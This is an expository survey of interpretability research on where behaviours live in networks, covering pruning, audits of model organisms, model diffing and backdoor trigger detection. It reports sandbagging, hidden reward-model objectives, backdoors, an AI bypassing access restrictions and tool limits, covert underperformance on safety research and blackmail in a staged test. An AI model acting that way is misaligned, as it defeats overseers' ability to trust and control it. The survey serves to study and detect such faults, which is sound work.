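A linear network uses all its weights on every input, so it cannot keep one part for poetry and another for code. In 2022, Saxe and colleagues analysed gated deep linear networks, in which each pathway is linear but gates switch pathways on or off depending on the input. The pathways can be thought of as racing to fit the data, and whichever learns first leaves less for the others to learn.

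Jarvis and colleagues used this idea to work out when one neuron takes over a task completely. They gave a linear network two hidden neurons, either of which could learn the whole task, which had one mode. For each neuron, let h be the outgoing weight and w the list of incoming weights. The imbalance

λ = h² − ‖w‖²

stays constant throughout training. With whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and equally variable, the neuron's learning speed depends on

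k = √(4s² + λ²)

If s is 1, raising λ from 0 to 3 raises k from 2 to 3.6. If one neuron has a much larger imbalance than the other, it can learn the whole task before the other has learned much, leaving nothing for the other to learn. If the imbalances are similar, both neurons learn part of the task. So whether the network specialises depends on how its starting weights are distributed. The calculation covers only neurons whose outgoing weights are larger than their incoming ones.

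They also tested the idea in an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct data. Increasing the scale of the starting weights made individual entries in the compressed version less likely to correspond to single factors, but the reconstructions stayed about as accurate. Good performance therefore doesn't show whether a network has specialised parts.

In the two-neuron calculation, specialisation means that one neuron does everything while the other is idle, so the calculation does not show that two tasks would each get their own neuron. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on the theory of gated networks to analyse non-linear ones. It describes structured mixed selectivity, in which neurons respond to organised combinations of factors and do not divide neatly into modules. If this account is right, a network's neurons should be organised, but not into a separate set for each task.

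The pattern of forgetting may indicate whether a network has specialised neurons. Jarvis and colleagues trained networks on one task and then another. In networks without specialised neurons, forgetting of the first task either rose steadily or fell steadily as the tasks became more similar. Networks with specialised neurons forgot most when the tasks were moderately similar, because the second task then reused and altered the neurons used for the first, whereas a very different task could use other neurons.

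### Skills that arrive separately

In 2023, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed the quantisation model, which treats a network's abilities as a long list of discrete skills. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first. It learns each skill quite suddenly, but its average error across thousands of skills falls smoothly. This would explain why the error of large models declines predictably as they grow, even though particular abilities seem to appear all at once.

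"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" illustrates its model with a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input consists of control bits, exactly one of which is 1, followed by task bits. The position of the 1 among the control bits selects a skill, and each skill depends on its own short list of task bits. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of the listed bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the control bits are 010, the task bits are 100110, and the second skill depends on the first, fourth and fifth task bits. All three are 1, and three is odd, so the answer is 1. Some skills come up much more often than others, and the network learns the common ones first.

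Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, found a simplified version that they could solve. Their model represents skill k by a function gₖ, which gives the right answer when skill k is selected (coded as 1 or −1) and 0 otherwise. The output is

f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + …

and training adjusts only the a's and b's. Because only one skill is active at a time, the skills do not interfere, and each product aₖbₖ follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network. The time a skill takes is inversely proportional to its frequency. In their main experiment, the frequency of skill k was proportional to k^−1.6, so the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first and the fifth about 13 times as long.

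A real network has to discover the functions gₖ, which slows its learning. Nam and colleagues estimated this delay from a two-layer network trained on a single skill. They then used that number in their model to predict when a similar network would learn each of five skills, and obtained an equivalent result with a transformer. This is a good test because they fixed the number before making the predictions. But the model represents each skill as a separate built-in function, so it has no neurons that skills could share. Its success shows that skills can be learned at different times, but doesn't show whether a network stores them in different places.

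The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, allowed several control bits to be 1 at once. The answer was then the parity of all the bits listed for the selected skills, so a composite of four skills with four bits each required the parity of 16 bits. They trained 40 networks on the four simple skills and the composite, all equally often, and 27 learned the composite within two billion examples. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it.

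The networks learned the simple skills before the composite, even though it was equally common, so frequency does not explain these results. The simple skills probably came first because the networks could reuse them in the composite. If skills in language models also build on one another this way, several behaviours may depend on the same earlier skill, and removing it would damage all of them.

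### Measuring specialisation from the loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes a trained network by how freely its weights can move without making its predictions worse. Take all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the trained network's, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. The local learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the imbalance above) measures how fast this volume shrinks:

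λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε approaches 0

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, measured from their trained values, and the loss rises by u² + v². The settings that raise the loss by less than ε form a disc with area πε, so halving ε halves the area and λ is 1. If the loss instead rises by (u + v)², equal and opposite changes to the two weights have no effect on it. The settings form a strip, halving ε reduces its area only to 71%, and λ is ½. A lower λ means that the data constrain the weights less, so researchers treat λ as a measure of how complex the learned solution is.

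Nobody can calculate these volumes for a language model, so researchers estimate λ by repeatedly nudging the weights at random, keeping them near their trained values, and averaging the rise in loss. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues refined this estimate by nudging only the weights of a single attention head, which gives a coefficient for that head, and by measuring the loss on one kind of text, such as code.

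They applied this to a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Early in training, the heads had similar coefficients. Later the coefficients diverged, and a clustering algorithm given only their curves over training sorted the heads into the same groups as a separate analysis of what the heads did. One group consisted of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Mr Dursley" has already occurred, they help to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mr". Another group had memorised common sequences of three or four tokens. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients.

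Measuring the coefficient separately for each type of text gave Wang and colleagues a prediction they could check. Two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a higher coefficient on code. When the researchers removed each head in turn, the damage from removing the head with the higher code coefficient was more concentrated on punctuation and other structural patterns.

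A head's role could also change during training, so its role at one stage is not a reliable guide to its role at the end. One first-layer head began by predicting simple sequences and later seemed to pass information to a second-layer head that matched brackets. Removing the first-layer head late in training damaged bracket matching, but removing it earlier damaged other predictions.

Wang and colleagues trusted the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values, because the theory assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is usually not true during training. They also tested only a tiny model, in which attention heads did little except match patterns in text.

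### Extensions to larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used random changes in the weights to group predictions instead of heads. For each attention head, they measured how a quantity tied to that head varied together with the model's loss on a given token. The values for all the heads form a profile of the model's response to that token. Work from 2025 had used such profiles to connect repeated patterns in text with induction heads in a three-million-parameter model.

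Gordon and colleagues computed profiles for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters. The model responded differently to an asterisk used for multiplication and one used for formatting, but similarly to different letters when they were variables after a multiplication sign. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a somewhat larger Pythia model. Tokens from the same cluster still had similar profiles in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

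Nobody chose these patterns in advance, which makes the method attractive for finding unnamed behaviours. But most of the patterns are simple, such as closing quotation marks and web page tags. Searching the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling was harder. A shared profile across all the heads also does not mean that a few heads are responsible.

Other researchers have applied singular learning theory to a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that such studies had no independent evidence of what the components did. To get that evidence, they used interventions to find 26 components of Pythia-1B that help it match brackets. They then compared the shape of the loss with the effect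 of removing each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs.

At the end of training, removing components with higher learning coefficients tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although the researchers had not identified the relevant components for that text.

Ji and colleagues measured how steeply the loss curves as a component's weights change, and compared changes in this curvature over time with changes in the effect of removing the component. The median correlation was 0.51, after allowing for the model's overall progress. When they replaced each component's own effect with the typical effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend across the whole model rather than the specialisation of particular parts.

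One measure did closely match the effect of removing individual components, with a correlation of 0.97. This measure is the curvature of the loss as a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down. The match is unsurprising because shrinking an output slightly is a mild form of removing it, so the measure is closer to an ablation than to an independent test.

Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of nudging weights changed them too much in this model. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, so the altered networks were no longer close to the trained one. When the weights were kept close enough, the estimate mainly reflected the method's assumptions. Estimates for other large models may have the same fault.

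### Trying to prune one skill and keep another

If skills had their own neurons, deleting the neurons for one skill would leave the others intact. Michaud and colleagues tested this with two skill trees. One consisted of three simple parity skills and their composite, and the other of three different skills and theirs. No task bit belonged to both trees, so nothing in the data required them to share neurons. The test had four steps:

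1. Train a network with two hidden layers on all eight tasks until it has learned them.
2. Score each neuron by how much deleting it changes the error on the first composite.
3. Delete neurons in order, starting with the lowest scores.
4. Retrain the pruned network for 1,000 steps and see which composites it can still do.

A thousand training steps are too few to learn a composite task from scratch, so if performance recovers in that time, part of the task's mechanism must have survived the pruning. Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while still recovering the first composite task. Often they could also recover some performance on the second, and some neurons had high scores for tasks in both trees. In other networks, the same procedure permanently removed the second composite task. The outcome varied with the network's width and with the random seed, which determines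 the starting weights, among other things. This fits Jarvis and colleagues' view that starting weights affect specialisation, though neither study tested the connection.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on the first composite, with a penalty called group lasso, which adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Two neurons with weights (3, 0) and (0, 4) have a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Putting both weights on one neuron, as (3, 4), reduces the penalty to 5 and allows the other neuron to be deleted. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first composite, and the networks never regained the second.

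This shows that ordinary training does not reliably separate skills, even when the data would allow it, and that a suitable penalty can make one skill compact. The extra training covered only the first tree and did not reward keeping the second, so the result does not show two skills in separate neurons of the same network.

The test also covers only neurons. Skills that share every neuron could still have separate directions, as in the four-neuron layer. Entangled neurons are therefore evidence against the claim that a few components produce a skill, but a few directions could still carry it.

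In a second experiment, Michaud and colleagues tried to cut Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, down to a model that only continues Python code. They deleted either the neurons and residual-stream entries that seemed least important for Python or a random selection of the same size. The targeted deletions did less damage at first, but retraining removed the difference. With half the neurons and a fifth of the stream's entries deleted, the final losses were about 1.300 and 1.301. The researchers therefore found no set of Python neurons that the model could not replace.

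The result is weaker than it sounds. The importance scores, which came from gradients, agreed well with the effects of real deletions for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for entries in the residual stream (0.05), so part of the targeted selection was close to random. Retraining also continued for over 5,000 steps, long enough for the remaining neurons to learn new functions. Finally, writing Python draws on so many abilities that it is unlikely to be compact. A narrower tendency might be compact, as with the harmful responses that became easier to separate after alignment training.

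Michaud and colleagues connect their results to a disagreement about what general models are. If a model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, researchers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want, but if its abilities come from one general algorithm, there may be no separate circuits to extract. Their experiments do not settle the question, because the pruning method was simple and a better one might separate more of the model's abilities.

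### Which predictions have been tested in language models

The theories have had their most precise successes in networks built to test them. In language models, researchers have mostly tested whether measurements inspired by a theory can identify meaningful parts, which is a weaker test than checking whether the theory predicts when or where a part will form.

| Prediction | Largest system tested | Result |
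|---|---|---|
| Each hidden neuron matches one part of the task | Small networks with a known teacher | Depends on the data, the number of neurons and the starting weights |
| Stronger modes arrive first | Linear networks and a small non-linear one | Held |
| Independent skills arrive in order of frequency | Two-layer networks and a transformer, on sparse parity | Held, but composite skills also depend on simpler ones |
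| Heads with different roles develop differently | A two-layer language model without MLPs | Held |
| Predictions made for similar reasons produce similar responses | Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters | Held for simple patterns in text |
| The shape of the loss shows which components matter | Pythia-1B | Held for artificial brackets, weakly for natural text |
| Different skills use separate neurons | Sparse-parity networks and Llama 3.2 1B | Often failed |

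None of these tests concerned a tendency such as flattery or refusal. Researchers could extend them by predicting when such a tendency will appear and which parts of the network will produce it, then checking those predictions against copies of the model saved during training.

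## Searching for a behaviour that no one has described in advance

A researcher must decide to study flattery before they can predict when it will appear during training. Most work on locating behaviours also starts with a named behaviour, and with examples that do and don't show it. An auditor checking a new model for unknown faults has no named behaviour or examples to start from.

An auditor must first find some evidence of the behaviour and then work out what it is. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no data set, however large and varied, can substitute for the inputs that trigger an unknown fault, and proposes studying the weights directly. That could work if a rare behaviour leaves some trace in the weights, or in the activations for ordinary prompts.

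Discovering what a model does is also different from discovering which parts do it. An auditor might notice that a model flatters users by chatting with it, and learn nothing about its neurons. A successful audit is therefore evidence about where a behaviour is located only if access to the model's internals helped the auditor. To find out whether it did, researchers need to compare auditors who have that access with auditors who don't.

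### Blind audits

To measure an auditor's success, researchers need to know which behaviour the auditor should find. They therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular unusual behaviour, and don't tell the auditors what that behaviour is.

In a game run in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model that rates answers during training. Three teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques used, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. In another game, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities, and investigators needed more than the models' outputs to identify which ones.

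Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models for it to audit, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers installed each behaviour in four ways. They trained models on either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it, then used a weaker or stronger method to train them not to confess to it.

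The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target model and tool. The table shows some of the overall results.

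| Extra tool | Needs access to internals | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many generated passages for the target to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the target write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the target's answers must start with | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

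The three best tools required no access to the model's internals. Chatting with the model was enough to find flattery and a few other behaviours that appear in ordinary answers.

Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some of the models. Among models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Among models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

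Individual cases varied widely around these averages. One model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation when a user asked about specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The activations clearly contained useful evidence, but two of the tools without internal access did slightly better, with 15 successes each. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. Making that model write users' messages did help, because the users it invented often said that they worked at Anthropic.

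The agent also missed evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a behaviour left no readable trace. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better, and Haiku 4.5 was well behind the best models by late 2026.

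Turning activations into sentences can make them easier for an agent to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector and another copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. The description must carry information about the vector for the reconstruction to be accurate, but the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. On a benchmark in which agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

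### Comparing a model with its original

Auditors sometimes also have a copy of the model from before its latest training, which they can compare with the current version. Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic likens it to a programmer reviewing the 50 lines of code that changed instead of rereading a million lines.

Subtracting the weights gives the exact change but does not explain it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead, on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

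1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Insert each average into a prompt designed to make the model name the word that the vector most resembles.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the average while it answers unrelated questions, and see what it brings up.

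Averaging the differences across texts keeps the part they share and removes the part that varies. Suppose three texts give differences of (3, 1), (2, −2) and (4, 1) in a layer with two neurons. The average is (3, 0), so only the change in the first neuron remains.

One of the models Minder and colleagues studied had been trained on risky financial advice. Its average difference resembled words such as "stocks" and "investments". When they steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply promoted high-growth shares.

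An agent based on GPT-5 received this material and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some showed emergent misalignment, some played a game about a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 required roughly the right subject, and higher grades required details.

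| Material given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences evidently helped a great deal, even compared with an agent that could send ten times as many prompts. But an auditor who learns that a model was fine-tuned on the subject of cakes still has to find out which false claims it now makes about them, and the agent using activation differences found most of the details in fewer than a third of the models.

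The trace of the small amount of narrow training at the end also stood out over the much broader chat training before it. The agent did about as well when the comparison was with the base model from before chat training, even though the difference then included everything the model had learned about being an assistant.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favouring cakes in every context. To test this, they set the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference to the original model's values. The fine-tuned model then did worse on its training texts in all three cases, and better on ordinary text in two. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted the model. So the trace makes the model constantly favour a subject, but the false beliefs about cakes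 may depend on something else.

This explanation implies that broader training should leave weaker traces, and Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as training texts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Minder and colleagues warned that model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning may be unrealistically easy to audit, and advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour.

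### Model organisms that are harder to read

Mixing in other data can also weaken the behaviour itself. In one small Llama model, the trace disappeared at a ratio of one unrelated text to ten, but the model also learned the false facts less well. A fair test would compare models that show the behaviour equally often.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. The researchers installed each quirk by several training methods, adjusting the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering and two methods that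 translate activations into words.

When the rates were matched, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and hardly changed it in four. Some of the weakening that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore reflect weaker behaviour, although the two studies used different models and methods.

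Other training choices mattered more. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but 10.8% of the time when Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into the model's preference optimisation by altering part of the original training data. They also trained "student" models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk. The average for these students was 16.3%, and it fell to 5.6% when the imitated model had acquired its quirk through preference optimisation. Quirks may be harder to detect in students because they are trained on answers in another model's usual style, not on the oddly uniform documents used in narrow fine-tuning.

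The altered preference training is closer to how an unplanned behaviour might arise, since the quirk develops alongside the model's other behaviours. Quirks trained this way were also among the hardest to detect by most measures. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect, though they haven't tested this. Their strongest results generally required the original model for comparison, and many commercial models have no obvious counterpart that lacks only the unwanted behaviour. All the models were small and the quirks benign, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a behaviour such as deception in a large model.

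### Comparing neurons and attention heads

Activation differences can reveal the subject of a learned behaviour without identifying the components involved. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, using model organisms of emergent misalignment, backdoors and subliminal learning. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

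Researchers compared fine-tuned models with the original model to find the neurons behind each trained behaviour and to build auditing methods for discovering the behaviour from the weights. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons had acquired in pretraining. If this holds generally, an auditor could describe the original model's neurons once and use those descriptions to interpret many later changes. The method requires the original model, and deliberate fine-tuning may have made these behaviours easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

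An exploratory experiment from August 2026 suggests that removing a behaviour and discovering it require different methods. The experimenter used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned through fine-tuning to give bad medical advice. On medical questions, copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36. The original model gave 30. Removing a single direction gave 10 safe answers, and putting three examples of safe advice in the prompt gave 23.

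The experiment also included a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models to find features that belong to only one. It found no feature specific to the fine-tuned model, and intervening on the closest candidate left just 1 safe answer. But the crosscoder was the only one of these methods that could have worked without anyone knowing that the problem was medical. The search for the 17 heads tested parts of the network and kept those that made medical answers safer, so it needed medical questions from the start. The failure of one crosscoder on one model is also only weak evidence against crosscoders in general, and the transplant itself needed different settings before it worked on a Llama model.

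Ranking parts of the network by how much fine-tuning had changed them gave a correlation of −0.167 with their effect on the answers. An auditor who used the size of the weight changes to choose heads would have done no better than one who chose at random, and perhaps slightly worse.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

An auditor may suspect what a backdoored model will do without knowing what triggers it. This is a practical problem. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that anyone who uploads such a model could also have added a backdoor.

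In November 2026, researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They first built a steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. It worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

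The failure concerns steering. A direction that cannot be used to switch off a backdoor might still be useful for detecting it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a defence that looks harmless on a benchmark may have made the model's writing worse.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the investigator knows the harmful action and has to find the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings of characters. They trained a steering vector to make the model perform the action without the trigger, then looked for sparse autoencoder features that resembled the vector. If the vector resembled a feature for the year 2028, that would suggest the trigger. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic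 settings. This may be partly because several steering vectors can produce the same output, so a vector could cause the harmful action without resembling the trigger.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) trained steering vectors without labelled examples and then examined how they changed a model's behaviour. Some of the vectors turned off refusals. Others made a model interpret the question "How do I mine for diamonds?" as one about a fantasy game. The method also detected backdoors that affected simple arithmetic in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A search like this can suggest behaviours that nobody thought to look for. It can also produce behaviours that the model would never show without the steering vector, so an auditor would still have to find an input that causes them on its own.

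More recent work has had some success with larger classes of backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to memorise the examples used to install a backdoor. Investigators can therefore try to make a model repeat fragments of those examples, which may contain the trigger. The trigger also produces distinctive patterns in the attention heads and the output, and they used both findings to build a scanner that reconstructs triggers. The scanner relies on an attacker having deliberately trained the model on a particular set of poisoned examples. A behaviour that emerged from millions of ordinary documents may not have left anything as specific to extract.

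*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested several approaches on a common benchmark, which includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could detect that a model had a backdoor, but none reliably revealed what it was. Detection alone is still useful because a company could refuse to use the model, but a developer who wanted to repair it would need to know more.

### Behaviours that arose unplanned

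Model organisms and backdoors are created deliberately, so somebody knows what behaviour was trained into the model. Nobody can check a theory about an accidental behaviour in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) listed several things Claude had done without authorisation. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

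According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour partly because such incidents need explaining. The team often has to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its surroundings influenced the decision. A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

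Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in one such investigation, to help diagnose several safety-related behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The autoencoders' descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. Such descriptions partly explain why a model behaved as it did on a particular occasion, but they do not show which part of training gave it the habit.

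In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research, which OpenAI had not planned. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI had therefore narrowed down the stage of training and identified a likely motive, but did not find the exact cause.

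When Claude 4 proved willing to blackmail someone in a staged test, Anthropic similarly considered whether its training on good behaviour had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether the model had generalised badly from training on other abilities, and whether the safety training had left gaps. All of these explanations concern the training data. If developers confirmed one, they would know what to change in the next model, but not which neurons or directions were responsible in the current one.

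Google DeepMind came closer to finding a cause for some of Gemini's behaviours. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario. An earlier "teacher" model often writes the example answers used in this stage. Deleting the examples that show a trait, the obvious remedy, worked surprisingly poorly.

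The researchers therefore applied the idea behind activation patching to training data. They kept a set of prompts fixed, changed which teacher model wrote the answers, trained a model on the result and tested it for the trait. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher. The negative emotions depended less on the teacher, although the prompts may not have been suitable for testing them. This is causal evidence about an unplanned behaviour, because the researchers changed the suspected source and retrained the model.

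Engels and Nanda still don't know, however, which examples, or which of their characteristics, pass the traits on. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the same prompts did not. The new answers may teach the opposite habit. Suppose each of 100 groups of answers pushes the model towards a trait by 1, and the trait appears when the total exceeds 50. Dropping ten groups leaves a total of 90, so the trait remains. If the ten replacement groups each push by −5, the total falls to 40 and the trait disappears, even though the original ten groups contributed no more to it than any other ten.

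## Whether the different methods find the same thing

Each of these lines of research has weaknesses, but if several methods support the same claim in different ways, that seems a good reason to believe it. Researchers who edit weights and those who steer activations both find they can control a behaviour through a small part of a network, and some theories predict that training should produce such parts. As Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko point out, task vectors, low-rank adapters and activation steering look different but share the claim that the relevant structure is low-dimensional and locally linear.

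The argument needs four premises:

1. Each line of research supports localisation.
2. All of them support the same version of it.
3. Their errors are independent, so if one method is wrong, the others are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.
4. The behaviours they tested are representative of behaviours in general.

The first premise holds for some of the evidence. Steering vectors and weight differences change behaviours, and deleting a few weights can suppress harmful responses. The theories support the premise less, because the best-tested ones predict the order in which a network learns, and the prediction that different skills use separate neurons often failed. The other three premises concern how the results fit together.

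### When agreement counts as evidence

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we should trust a result more if we can detect or derive it in several independent ways, and called such results robust. He also warned that methods can look independent when they are not. His example was a series of mathematical models of group selection, the evolution of traits that help a group at a cost to its members. All the models showed weak group selection, but they shared simplifying assumptions that would have made it look weak whether or not it was.

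Likelihood ratios show how much this matters. A result's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a method gives a positive result for 90% of behaviours that are localised and 30% of those that aren't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the odds start even, three independent results with this ratio raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96% that the behaviour is localised.

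Now suppose the methods share a flaw, so that when one is wrong about a behaviour, each of the others has a 75% chance of being wrong too. The first result still has a ratio of 3, but the second and third each have a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2. The odds are then 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. Together, the second and third results raise the probability less than half as much as one independent result would.

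Multiplying the ratios also assumes that all three results concern the same hypothesis. But one might support the claim that a few directions carry the behaviour, another that it depends on a few weights, and a third that a few attention heads produce it. Each claim then has odds of only 3 to 1, and if the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.75³, or 42%.

Nobody knows the real ratios for this research, but Jonah Schupbach's 2018 proposal gives a rough way to judge them. He proposed that a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. He ruled this out by testing powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too, whereas testing pollen from more plants would have left it open.

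### How a weight change appears in activations

Weights and activations are not separate sources of evidence in the way that pollen and glass are, because the weights determine the activations. If θ stands for a model's weights, δ for a small change to them and h for the activations at some layer, then

h(θ + δ) − h(θ) ≈ Dδ

where the matrix D contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each weight. Every small weight change therefore produces a shift in activations that is approximately the derivative times the change.

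A rank-one adapter shifts a layer's output by B multiplied by A's readout of the input x. Suppose B is (0.6, 0.8) and two inputs have readouts of 5 and 10. The outputs shift by (3, 4) and (6, 8), which both point along B. A researcher who installs a behaviour with this adapter and then compares the layer's outputs before and after will find that they differ along a single direction because of the choice of adapter, whatever the behaviour is.

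Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested the link on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using a task about true and false statements. They took one gradient step and averaged the resulting shift in activations at each layer. They also built a steering vector from 80 labelled pairs by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. The cosine between the shift and the steering vector peaked at about 0.58, in layers 19 and 20, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Adding either vector to the original model's activations had a similar effect on its answers, and adding the shift from the gradient step raised accuracy by up to ten points.

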